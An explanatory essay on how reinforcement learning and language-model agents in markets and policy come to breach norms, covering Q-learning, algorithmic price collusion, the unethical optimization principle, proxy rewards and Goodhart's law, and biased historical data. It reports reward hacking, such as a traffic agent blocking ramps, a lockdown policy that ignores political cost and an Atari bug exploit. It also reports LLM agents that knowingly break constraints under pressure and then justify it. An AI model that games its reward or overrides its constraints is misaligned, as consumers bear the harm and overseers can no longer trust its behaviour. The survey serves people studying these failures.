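# Reinforcement learning agents in politics and markets: how learnt strategies breach human norms, and how they might be constrained

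## Learning agents, rewards and human norms

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called an agent, tries an action, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Engineers use the method when they can score a result but cannot write down the steps that lead to it, as in playing backgammon, running a cooling plant or bidding for advertising space. In a market or an election campaign, the score is usually a proxy objective, a quantity such as profit or vote share that is easy to measure and stands in for what people care about. People regard some ways of raising such a score as wrong, and an agent can find them by trial and error even though nobody asked for them.

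The terms "agent" and "policy" mislead newcomers to this field. "Agent" means only that the human designer is one step removed from the choice of action. It does not imply responsibility or awareness, as Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) point out in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A "policy" is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, not a government policy. A tax schedule or an interest-rate rule would belong to the agent's environment, which includes everything outside the agent, such as customers, rivals and other programs.

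### How a shop's agent learns a price

In an invented example, a shop sells one product and has one rival. Each morning an agent sets the shop's price either high or low. The state is the information the agent has when it chooses, here whether the rival's price was high or low yesterday. The action is the price the agent sets, and the reward is the shop's profit that day.

The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

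G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a profit of 60 every day is worth 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600. Suppose the shop could instead earn 80 today by undercutting the rival, after which a price war would hold profit at 45 a day. That is worth 80 + 0.9 × 450 = 485, which is less than 600. At γ = 0 only today's profit counts, so undercutting is better because it earns 80 rather than 60.

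The agent starts out knowing none of this. Q-learning, a method that Watkins set out in a doctoral thesis of 1989, builds up a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. An entry is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each day the agent corrects one entry. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the rule in its standard form:

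Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α determines how far one day's experience moves the estimate. Let α be 0.1 and let the table stand like this:

| Rival's price yesterday | Estimate for the high price | Estimate for the low price |
|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 520 |
| Low | 400 | 450 |

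The rival's price was high yesterday. The low price has the higher entry in the table, but this kind of learner occasionally picks an action at random to see what happens, and today it picks the high price. The shop earns 60 and the rival's price stays high. The new evidence is 60 + 0.9 × 520 = 528, which is 28 above the old estimate, so the entry rises by a tenth of that, from 500 to 502.8. The next day the agent follows the table and undercuts the rival. It earns 80, the rival cuts its price in reply, and the new evidence is 80 + 0.9 × 450 = 485. The entry for the low price drops from 520 to 516.5.

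Two days have narrowed the gap from 20 to 13.7. If more days like these follow and the bottom row doesn't change, the order will reverse and the shop's policy will be to charge the high price, even though the program contains no rule about price wars.

Q-learning converges on the correct values when the table is small, the environment is fixed and every action is tried enough times. Most real problems have too many states for a table, so engineers replace it with a neural network (deep reinforcement learning) and lose the general guarantee of convergence. Rawat describes the resulting methods as brittle, sensitive to their settings and dependent on large amounts of data. Learning is harder still when a rival is also learning, because the environment changes as each side adapts. In such cases the designer often cannot predict the policy from the algorithm and the reward alone.

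### Where the experience comes from

The shop learns in a live market, where every trial of a bad price costs money. Self-play avoids that cost because the agent plays against copies of itself. In the early 1990s, Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used one neural network to judge positions for both players, so each improvement also made its opponent stronger. After 1.5 million games, one version came close to the level of the former world champion Bill Robertie, and it had found positional strategies that human players then adopted. Self-play can thus find strategies that no person has demonstrated. But because no people take part, the game includes the restraint people show one another only if a programmer builds it in.

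Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. Meta trained an advertising bidder this way, on logs of roughly 200,000 week-long campaigns, because a slightly worse policy used in live auctions could have lost millions of dollars within hours. The logs contain no outcomes for actions nobody took, so the agent may greatly overestimate their value. Meta's engineers therefore added a penalty that lowers the estimated value of bids outside the record. Such precautions keep the agent close to the recorded decisions, whether those were good or bad.

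Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are also trained with rewards, but in a different way. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI first fitted a model to answers that people had written. It then asked people to compare pairs of the model's answers, and used those comparisons to build a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. That prediction served as the reward, which therefore stands for the approval of human raters. An episode consisted of one prompt, one answer of at most a thousand tokens (word fragments) and one score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No customer, competitor or voter responds to the model's answer during an episode.

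### Trained in a market, or told to make money there

A pricing agent trained in a market and a language model told to make money there can end up charging the same price for quite different reasons. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a ready-made language model set each firm's price in a simulated market that earlier economists had used to train Q-learners. They instructed the model, in lay terms, to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention retaliating or avoiding price wars, or reveal that the competitor was a computer. After each period the model saw all the prices and its own sales. Prices soon settled well above the level that would result if each firm set its best price given the other's. The August 2026 version of the paper confirms this result with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

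A Q-learner reaches such prices only after long and costly training, and its conduct results from the reward and the rivals it met during that training. The language model needed no training in the market. It already had a disposition from earlier training on other material, which the wording of the instructions then shaped. Changing a few lines near the top of the prompt was enough to move prices up or down. Fish and colleagues leave open what in that earlier training makes the models wary of price wars. Anyone tracing a bad strategy to its source therefore has to look at the reward function and training environment for a Q-learner, and at the prompt and the developer's training for a language model.

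The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents set prices in a series of simulated markets, and an optimiser uses the records to rewrite a shared set of instructions, which begins as "(no extra instruction)". This is also learning from a market, with the results stored as text in the instructions.

### What a norm is

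A norm is a standard of conduct that people hold one another to. Courts and regulators enforce legal norms, such as the ban on agreeing prices with a competitor. Social norms rest on other people's disapproval. Customers may hold it against a shop that it doubled the price of bottled water after a flood, even if no law forbade it. A moral norm, such as the duty not to deceive someone who trusts you, is supposed to bind people whether or not anyone enforces it. These kinds overlap, and a seller who lies about a product's safety breaks all three. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, adds that norms vary with culture and situation and often grow out of repeated dealings without anyone writing them down. Many of the norms that govern trade and politics are unwritten, so a programmer can't copy them from a text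 as they could a statute.

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, sorts norms by form. An obligation, written O(p), requires p; a prohibition, F(p), rules it out; and a permission, P(p), allows it. Each can be defined in terms of the others. For example, prohibiting lying means obliging people not to lie, and an act is permitted exactly when it is not prohibited. Norms also have conditions and exceptions, such as when a car, which must normally keep off the pavement, may drive onto it to let a fire engine pass.

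Besides these rules, some norms determine what an act counts as. In Alcaraz's example, a person who takes an item from a shop without paying is stealing, unless that person is the manager. A pricing agent's log contains only prices, sales and dates, so somebody has to supply the rule by which a pattern of numbers counts as gouging, deceiving or discriminating.

### Three routes to a breach

In the simplest case, an agent's objective omits a norm, so the agent complies only while compliance is profitable. Rawat simulates a fishery in which one rule maximises each period's profit and ignores the stock of fish. It harvests 50% more than the stock can sustain, and the fish are gone in about fifteen periods. A far-sighted planner with the same profit function keeps the fishery going. Neither objective includes a duty to leave fish for anyone else, and the planner preserves the stock because living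 fish bring in money later.

Evidence from a live market suggests that such omissions matter. On Alibaba's search-advertising platform, a bidding agent that optimised only its own advertiser's results raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% in a test on ten advertisers with no keywords in common. Among a thousand competing advertisers, the gain fell to 6% because the agents bid up one another's costs. It rose to 13% once the engineers added all advertisers' results to each agent's reward. Bidding against a competitor breaches no norm, but the agents did not account for the harm they caused others until the reward included it.

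An agent may still earn more by breaking a norm even when its reward includes a penalty for doing so. Suppose a forbidden sales tactic brings the shop an extra 30 a day, the fine is 200, and inspectors catch one instance in ten. The expected fine is 20, so the tactic nets 10 a day, and the agent will learn to use it through Q-learning, just as it learnt the better price. Adjusting the reward is nonetheless among the most common ways of building ethics into these agents, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of the literature up to January 2024. Alcaraz objects that a penalty the agent can weigh against its other rewards turns an obligation into a negotiable preference. A larger fine would stop this particular shop, but the agent would still be weighing the fine against the profit.

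An agent may also follow the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. People do this too. During the Covid lockdowns, some adopted a dog because dog owners were allowed out for walks. Whether this is a breach depends on whether the norm is judged by its wording or its purpose. Because the problem lies in the wording, a heavier penalty for the forbidden act does not fix it.

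### Breach without intention

A table of numbers can break a rule when the rule is about conduct and its effect on somebody else. A norm against overcharging, for example, protects the buyer, who pays the same inflated price whether a greedy owner or a Q-table chose it. The facts are enough to establish a breach of such a norm, and the shop-theft rule above likewise makes no mention of what the person was thinking. Economists have taken a similar approach to prices. Fish and colleagues adopt a working definition of algorithmic collusion that covers high prices produced by learning algorithms without human design, and it requires no plan or agreement.

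Some norms depend on a state of mind. Lying, in the ordinary sense, requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, and several legal offences require intent. In such cases, one can say that an agent did what the norm is meant to prevent without deciding whether it lied or committed the offence. A breach also does not show which of the people who chose the objective, trained the agent or deployed it should be held responsible.

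### In use, and in simulation

Companies already use reinforcement learning, mostly in narrow roles. In a March 2026 survey, Rawat found that field uses are rare and that few are well documented. The documented ones include a component of YouTube's recommender that the company judged by watch time, Meta's bidder, and the system that matches drivers to passengers at the ride-hailing company DiDi. As of October 2025, Alibaba uses a learnt policy to restock more than 100,000 products on its Tmall marketplace. Companies have also used reinforcement learning to set prices. Tmall ran field experiments on thousands of products from 2018, and a Chinese hotel chain, after a trial in five hotels, adopted a learning system that sets average discounts. The agent typically controls one quantity inside an older system, and the gains tend to be one or two per cent.

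None of these field cases comes from campaigning, bargaining or taxation. In finance, the trading study that Rawat examines tested its agent on historical order data, not on a live exchange, and many other papers with "real-world" in their descriptions also report only simulations or backtests.

Companies are also starting to use language models in pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among those that have recently adopted generative pricing tools. The wider spread of "AI pricing" is weaker evidence of learning agents in pricing, because the term also covers other kinds of software. The tools in Associated Press' *Consumer Apprehension Grows as U.S. Retailers Adopt AI-Assisted Pricing Tools* (2026), for example, predict how customers might respond to a price, which a program can do without reinforcement learning.

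Research on the breaches themselves relies far more heavily on simulation. Vishwanath and colleagues found mostly grid worlds and other toy problems, along with two moderately sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. Experiments on pricing usually pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other in a highly stylised market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) stresses that real firms differ in their models, prompts and information. Such experiments can establish that a reward and a learning method are enough to produce a forbidden strategy, but there is little evidence on how often that happens in actual trade or politics.

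## Why a search for the highest return tends to pick norm-breaking strategies

An agent that compares thousands of ways of selling a product ends up using the one with the highest score. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) argue in *An unethical optimization principle* that if one in twenty of those ways breaks a norm, the agent will usually choose a norm-breaking one more often than one time in twenty, unless its objective accounts for the trouble such strategies cause later. Their argument is about the statistics of maxima and doesn't depend on any particular learning algorithm.

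### A cost that arrives later

For each strategy s, they write the owner's true return as

T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s)

All the returns are adjusted for the risk the owner takes to earn them. A(s) is the apparent return, which the software maximises. C(s) is the cost to the owner if other people later find out about the strategy and respond with fines, compensation claims or boycotts. Q(s) is every other error in the forecast. Strategies with a positive C(s) count as unethical, or "red", and the rest count as ethical, or "green". The software has data on A(s) but not C(s), so it cannot distinguish red strategies from green ones.

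Beale and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. In 2018 a British newspaper reported that several insurers quoted noticeably higher premiums for a fictitious "Mohammed Smith" than for a "John Smith" with otherwise identical details. A strategy here is a rule that turns a customer's data into a quote. A rule that uses names may look profitable at first, while the lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation come later.

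Red strategies look better to such a searcher because the bill is missing. Rearranging the formula gives A(s) = [T(s) − Q(s)] + C(s). Beale and colleagues assume that the part in brackets has the same distribution for both kinds of strategy, so that wrongdoing is neither better nor worse business once every cost is in. If both kinds then earn 100 on average, and the red ones incur an average penalty of 20, the red ones will appear to earn 120. Penalties also differ from one red strategy to the next, which under mild conditions spreads their apparent returns more widely. Two numbers describe the advantage: Δ is the amount by which the red average exceeds the green one, and the red standard deviation is 1 + γ times the green one. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor of the previous section.)

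The unethical odds ratio, Υ, measures how much the search favours red strategies. Let η be the share of strategies that are red and p the probability that the search picks a red one. Then

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

If 5% of the strategies are red, the odds of drawing a red one at random are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. An odds ratio of 10 raises the odds to 0.53, a probability of about 35%. If only 1% are red, the same ratio gives a probability of about 9%.

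### Thin tails and fat tails

The size of Υ depends on how many strategies the software compares and on how often extreme returns occur. Suppose first that green returns follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that red returns follow the same curve shifted up by Δ = 0.5. At an apparent return x standard deviations above the green average, the red curve is e^(Δx − Δ²/2) times as high as the green one, which is 2.4 times at x = 2, 6.5 times at x = 4 and almost 18 times at x = 6. The winner of a larger search usually has a higher return, where the red advantage is greater. As the number of strategies grows without limit, the probability of a red winner therefore tends to one, however small the red share. With Gaussian returns this happens if either Δ or γ is positive.

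Pareto returns behave differently. They have a fat tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not vanishingly so: the chance of a return above x is x^(−ν), where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. Stretching the red returns by 1 + γ changes that chance to roughly (1 + γ)^ν · x^(−ν). The ratio of the two chances is (1 + γ)^ν at every high x, so searching further does not add to the red advantage, and Υ tends to

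Υ* = (1 + γ)^ν

The head start Δ drops out because it is negligible beside a huge return. For ν = 7, the ratio is about 1.4 when γ is 0.05 and about 17 when γ is 0.5. With a red share of 5%, the winner is red about 7% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second.

Beale and colleagues also simulated finite searches, each covering 10,000 strategies, of which 10% were red. They used both the Gaussian distribution and Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails get fatter as its "degrees of freedom" fall. The table gives the percentage of searches with a red winner.

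| Distribution of returns | No red advantage | Δ = 0.5 only | γ = 0.2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10.2 | 41.4 | 54.0 | 86.8 |
| Student's t, 12 degrees of freedom | 9.8 | 20.4 | 33.7 | 50.1 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 9.7 | 11.8 | 17.9 | 20.7 |

In the bottom row, the search is already close to its limit, which is about 19% by the formula. (The paper's text gives 15%, apparently by mistake.) In the top row, a larger search would make the problem worse.

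Fat tails offer this protection only if the red and green tails are equally fat. If the red tail is fatter, a red strategy wins with certainty in the limit. A fraud that usually earns little and very occasionally earns a fortune might have such a tail.

### Inspecting the winners first

A compliance officer cannot read a million pricing rules. Beale and colleagues advise ranking a sample of strategies by apparent return and examining the top of the list by hand. The software is most likely to use those strategies, and a disproportionate share of them should be norm-breaking. Finding the norm-breaking ones also shows designers which parts of the strategy space contain them, so that they can change the search.

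The same inspection gives a rough estimate of the red share in the whole space. If a fraction f of the inspected strategies are red, the estimate is

η ≈ f / [(1 − f)Υ + f]

If 70 of the top 200 strategies are red and Υ is 10, then η is about 5%. But the inspector has to know Υ to calculate this, and Υ depends on Δ, γ and the tail, which take further samples to estimate.

The share of red strategies at the top of the list also differs from the chance that the winner is red. In the simulated Gaussian searches with both advantages, only 39% of the top 200 strategies were red, compared with 87% of the winners. With the fattest tails in the table, a statistical test on the top 200 detected the difference between red and green returns about 5% of the time, which is how often it would report a difference if there were none. Beale and colleagues themselves warn against trusting the precision of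 such estimates. The advice to look at the winners is still good, because an inspector who finds a discriminatory pricing rule there can remove it without estimating anything.

### How far the assumptions hold

The limits are derived by treating every strategy's return as an independent draw, but charging 9.99 and charging 10.00 are almost the same strategy. Beale and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting how many roughly independent extremes a strategy space contains. To illustrate this, they joined 1,001 independent random values with straight lines. The resulting curve has infinitely many points, but extreme values a unit or two apart were independent of one another. Likewise, a shop with a million possible price lists may have only a few thousand that really differ. With Gaussian returns, a smaller search lowers the chance of a red winner, so in practice that chance may be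 far from the limit of certainty.

The formula also assumes that the software draws strategies at random and keeps the best. Language-model developers do something similar when they generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. A Q-learner instead improves one policy step by step. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the two approaches theoretically, without new experiments on models. Best-of-n can only return answers that the model already produces occasionally. If one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the score, 10,000 draws will include one about 1% of the time. Training changes the probabilities and can make very rare behaviour common, but a learner may never find a flaw far from its starting policy. The principle could thus overstate or understate the risk for a reinforcement learning agent, and Beale and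 colleagues tested it only on simulated numbers.

Their point of comparison is also open to question. In Dunning's *New mathematical principle used to prevent AI from making unethical decisions*, Battey compares commercial AI with a less sophisticated system that picks a strategy arbitrarily. No firm operates that way, because human managers look for profitable strategies too. Beale and colleagues cite $276 billion in penalties on banks for misconduct that was too early to have involved AI. A regulator cannot tell from the odds ratio whether an agent will break more norms than the manager it replaces, although software can usually compare far more strategies than a manager can.

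The argument depends largely on the assumption that wrongdoing looks more profitable. Plenty of wrongful conduct, such as insulting customers, is bad for business. If red strategies earned less than green ones by more than the missing penalty, Δ would be negative and the search would tend to avoid them. Beale and colleagues reply, in effect, that a small unethical change could presumably make almost any ethical strategy more profitable. Some experimental support comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which agents pursue goals through text-based stories and can choose ethical or unethical actions. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), reinforcement learning agents trained without ethical guardrails achieved the most there and also behaved worst. However, payoffs in fiction are weak evidence about what is profitable in an actual market.

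A more basic problem is that Beale and colleagues define an unethical strategy by its expected penalty. If a lender overcharges people who never find out, C(s) is zero and the strategy counts as green. A company's refusal to discriminate would count as red if it led to a boycott. In their argument, red strategies look too good because the score omits a cost to the owner. A wrong that nobody punishes has no such cost, so even a fully informed profit-maximiser would choose it if it were profitable. The principle is therefore about owners who would regret their agent's choice, and it leaves out people harmed at no cost to the owner.

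### When honest dealing pays

One objection to the principle is that many businesses depend on repeat customers. Suppose the shop that earns 60 a day by dealing honestly could cheat its customers and earn 80 a day for five days, but then only 30 a day for good once word spread. At a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is worth 600 and cheating about 505. An agent that learns in this market for long enough will find that honesty earns more, because the customers' response affects its own reward. Part of C(s) has moved into A(s).

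The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At a discount factor of 0.5, honesty is worth 120 and cheating 157. If every training episode stops after five days, cheating wins at any discount factor, because the agent never experiences the loss of customers. For honesty to win, customers must also notice that the shop has cheated them and have somewhere else to go. When the harm falls on outsiders, as with a polluted river, repeat business gives the shop no reason to stop.

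### A pandemic policy that ignored politics

The score may leave out harm to people other than the agent's owner. Reward misspecification is any mismatch between the reward an engineer writes down and what the engineer wants. An agent that exploits the mismatch is reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied reward hacking in four simulated settings, including one about government policy during the Covid pandemic.

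The simulated population was modelled on Austin, Texas, and the social-distancing rules had five stages. Each day the agent saw test results, but not the true number of infections, and then raised, lowered or kept the current stage. The intended reward, which the researchers call the true reward, balanced public health, the economy and political cost. The agent trained on a proxy that left out political cost.

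Agents with larger neural networks tightened the rules earlier than agents with smaller ones. They kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so they scored well on the proxy reward. But they imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of illness, which Pan and colleagues considered politically damaging because it might provoke unrest. The larger networks did worse on the true reward, and the decline was sudden. The policy changed in kind at a certain network size, which was hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller networks.

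Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies. Five led to a lower true reward, four of them abruptly. Leaving political cost out of the pandemic reward lowered the true reward, but underweighting health did not. The true reward also fell where it was positively correlated with the proxy, as it was in all but one of the cases. So an engineer can check that a proxy usually rises and falls with the real goal and still end up with a harmful policy.

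Whether the early lockdown breached a norm is debatable. Many people would accept strict rules in exchange for empty intensive-care wards, and the "true" reward was also a formula that researchers had written. But the experiment shows that step-by-step learners, and not just random searches, can find strategies that sacrifice whatever the score omits. This result didn't depend on assuming that wrongdoing is profitable.

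### Why a good proxy fails when an agent maximises it

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains how a proxy can fail even when it correlates positively with the true goal. Engineers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour, but optimisation leads the agent away from that behaviour. In traffic, for example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter journeys, but this correlation comes from human driving, in which drivers hardly ever block ramps. In a simulation, an agent rewarded for average speed blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. By the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour.

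In the pandemic simulation, the base policy scored −12.26 on the true reward and an agent trained on the proxy scored −29.57. Laidlaw and colleagues then penalised the agent for straying from the situations that the base policy usually produces. The best penalised agent scored −10.24. This avoided most of the harm from training on the proxy and beat the base policy, but it fell far short of the −2.65 scored by an agent trained on the true reward.

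Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study it mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, writing a measure as the goal plus an error. When both are Gaussian, the measure becomes less useful only very slowly as selection gets stricter. When the error has a fatter tail than the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and further selection does harm. As a rough guide for fat-tailed errors, they suggest that selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. This seems at first to contradict Beale and colleagues, who found that fat tails gave some protection.

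The two results are compatible because they concern fat tails in different parts of the score. In Beale and colleagues' model, the returns of red and green strategies are both fat-tailed, so a very high return is only modest evidence of wrongdoing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead model the error as fat-tailed, which means that a very high score probably contains a large error. Fat-tailed returns therefore shouldn't reassure a regulator who doesn't yet know where the fat tail comes from.

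Both models mostly treat the error as independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When the goal and error are both Gaussian, the goal keeps improving as the measure rises, provided that the goal varies more than the error. In another example, where large errors tend to occur when the goal is low, maximising the measure drives the goal towards its minimum. The second case is the worrying one for norms, since a sales tactic may score highly because it causes harm that the score doesn't measure.

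### Writing a better score, and what that leaves unsolved

If the problem is a term missing from the reward function, one response is to find it and add it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses preferences between outcomes to correct a faulty proxy. It did substantially better on Pan and colleagues' benchmark problems than learning a reward from preferences alone. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst reward function that still has a given correlation with the proxy, without identifying the missing term. This improved worst-case results in five simulated environments, but the guarantee holds only if the true reward is among the functions they allow for.

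Asking a language model to write the reward is less promising. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave Gemini 3 extremely detailed descriptions of what the reward should capture in three tasks, including pandemic lockdowns. Its reward functions were often no better aligned with the intended one than those it wrote without any description. They got better results by presenting pairs of imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under lighter rules, and inferring the reward's weights from the choices. However, a formula or a language model made those choices, so the experiment does not show whether people's own preferences would be as consistent.

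Improving the reward also cannot fix a faulty simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from learning environments that allow behaviour the designers never intended. Pan and colleagues encountered the second problem in an Atari game. Some agents exploited a bug that kept their plane motionless at the start of a level, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting.

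Language-model agents can also break norms when the objective and the constraint are correctly specified, so that the designer has no missing term to restore. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that in such cases, advanced models under pressure to reach a goal sometimes recognise the constraint, break it and write out a justification.

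## How historical data shapes what an agent learns to do

An agent with a well-chosen score can still learn a forbidden strategy from its data. Many agents first learn from records of what people did, and those records include people's prejudices and lies. Once an agent is in use, its own decisions also shape the records it learns from next.

### Copying people

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict what a person would do, adjusting it until it gives the recorded actions the highest possible probability. This training doesn't consider profit or fairness. Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 80% of applicants from one district and 50% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. The policy that best fits their record approves applicants at the same rates. Deleting the district from the data doesn't remove this disparity if other columns, such as the applicant's school, reveal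 the district.

An agent learns deceit from historical data in the same way, because training treats false statements like any others. If salespeople falsely told 30% of hesitant customers that a discount would end that night, a program trained on their chats will learn to tell about 30% of hesitant customers the same thing.

A program that imitates people can also behave more uniformly than they do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, discuss chess programs trained on the moves of weaker players. When these programs mostly pick the most probable move, they seem to outplay the people they learnt from, because each player's mistakes average out. But averaging does not remove a prejudice that most loan officers share. If officers refused 60% of applicants from a district, a program that always takes the most probable action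 will refuse all of them.

Copying strong players works less well. Programs trained on the games of top Go experts, for example, have reached only a middling expert level. Engineers who want an agent to make better decisions than the recorded ones therefore add a reward.

### Learning from logged decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is meant to produce an agent that outperforms the people whose recorded decisions it learns from, but the agent can badly misjudge actions they never took. In a live market, an agent that overestimates the value of a price can try it, earn less than expected and lower its estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed log can't test its estimates this way. Because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated.

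Lowering the estimates for rarely tried actions, as Meta did for its advertising bidder, can prolong past discrimination when the actions are decisions about people. A lender might have records of 2,000 loans in one district and 20 in another, with 90% of borrowers repaying in both. Because the second sample is smaller, its standard error is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the first. If the program subtracts two standard errors, its estimated repayment rates fall to 88.7% in the first district and 76.6% in the second. A lender that needs 80% to break even will then refuse everyone in the second district.

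Refusing these applicants also prevents the lender from finding out that it was wrong. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that a hiring program receives feedback only on the people the firm hired. Likewise, a program that predicts reoffending can learn only from released prisoners. A lender could collect the missing data by making some loans at random, but it would have to accept the losses.

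Logs also omit things the original decision-makers knew. The officers may have picked those 20 borrowers after meeting them, while the log contains only income and address. The 90% repayment rate would then partly reflect the officers' judgement, and a program that approved everyone with a similar income would have a higher default rate.

A repayment log usually leaves out the costs to the borrower. A debt collector's records might list every call and every payment but not which borrowers went without food to pay. An agent trained on them could not learn which calls caused that harm, however many records it had.

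### Pricing from a firm's own sales

A firm can also use its records to fit a model of demand and choose the price that looks best in the model. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies a simple version of this. In each period, a program fits a straight line to the firm's own past prices and sales, sets the price with the highest predicted revenue, and adds the result to its records. The line leaves out rivals' prices, which a firm may be unable to observe quickly enough.

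In a simple example, two firms with no costs each sell 10 − 2p + q units, where p is the firm's own price and q is its rival's. A firm's best reply to its rival's price is (10 + q) / 4, so the competitive price, at which both firms are making their best reply, is 3.33. Each firm then earns 22.2. If they set prices jointly, as a monopolist would, each would charge 5 and earn 25.

Now suppose that the two firms have always charged the same price. When both charged p, each sold 10 − 2p + p, or 10 − p. The program fits that line exactly, so it predicts revenue of p(10 − p), which is highest at 5, the monopoly price.

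With the rival's price at 5, the firm could raise its revenue from 25 to 28.1 by cutting its own price to 3.75. But the fitted line predicts that revenue would fall to 23.4, because every past price cut coincided with a cut by the rival and so attracted few extra customers. Both firms keep their prices at 5 without any threat of retaliation, unlike the Q-learners that sustain high prices by punishing price cuts.

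Partial correlation has a smaller effect. Let r be the average change in the rival's price that accompanied a change of 1 in the firm's own. Once both firms charge their historical average, that price must be 10 / (3 − r):

| r | Price at which both firms settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 5.00 |

Baek and colleagues' main contribution is to show how the correlation can arise between firms that start out independently. Each firm first tries random prices. If both try prices around 2, their first fitted lines will be roughly right, and both will move towards the best reply to 2, which is 3. Both firms' prices were low early on and higher later, so the two are correlated in each firm's history. This makes customers appear less sensitive to price than they are, so both firms raise their prices further.

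Baek and colleagues prove that prices eventually exceed the competitive level if the firms' average test prices are similar enough and lie on the same side of that level. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of averages meet this condition. They also calculate the price that firms would approach with identical averages, very little random variation and unlimited time. In the example, firms that started around 2 would end at 5, and firms that started around 4 would end at 4.

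The proof assumes identical firms, linear demand in which a firm's own price matters more than its rivals', and fixed limits on prices. No firm models its rivals, and all firms stop deliberate testing after the first phase. To relax some of these assumptions, Baek and colleagues simulated 801 rental homes in Boston, each priced as if by a separate firm, with non-linear demand. Rents rose above the competitive benchmark across a wide range of starting conditions, sometimes within five pricing periods. But they had set that benchmark equal to Boston's observed rents, so the simulation can't show whether actual landlords charge too much.

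Continued testing can remove the effect. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), sellers test prices by adding independent random changes to them. If those changes do not shrink over time, prices converge to the competitive level, because each seller can separate the effect of its own price from that of its rivals' prices. If the changes fade, prices can settle at many different levels. In the paper's simulations, near-monopoly prices appeared when sellers reduced their testing on the same schedule and vanished when one seller tested much more than the other.

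Sellers also have a financial reason to include rivals' prices, since a seller that does so in Wu and Zeevi's model earns more in the long run than one that doesn't. It is therefore doubtful that firms would profit by deliberately leaving those prices out, but a firm that lacks the data may still do so. Together, the two papers suggest that the danger is greatest where firms begin with similar prices and then stop experimenting.

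### Predictive policing

The pricing program learns from sales that its own prices helped to produce. Police forces can create a similar feedback loop by sending patrols wherever a program forecasts crime. One such program, PredPol, uses a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded incident temporarily raises the forecast for its area. Officers sent there may record more incidents, which then enter the data for the next forecast.

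In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published predictive policing algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated that people used illegal drugs at about the same rate throughout the city, yet some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas, according to an account by the American Mathematical Society. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on police records, it selected mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods for patrols. When they simulated patrols discovering extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

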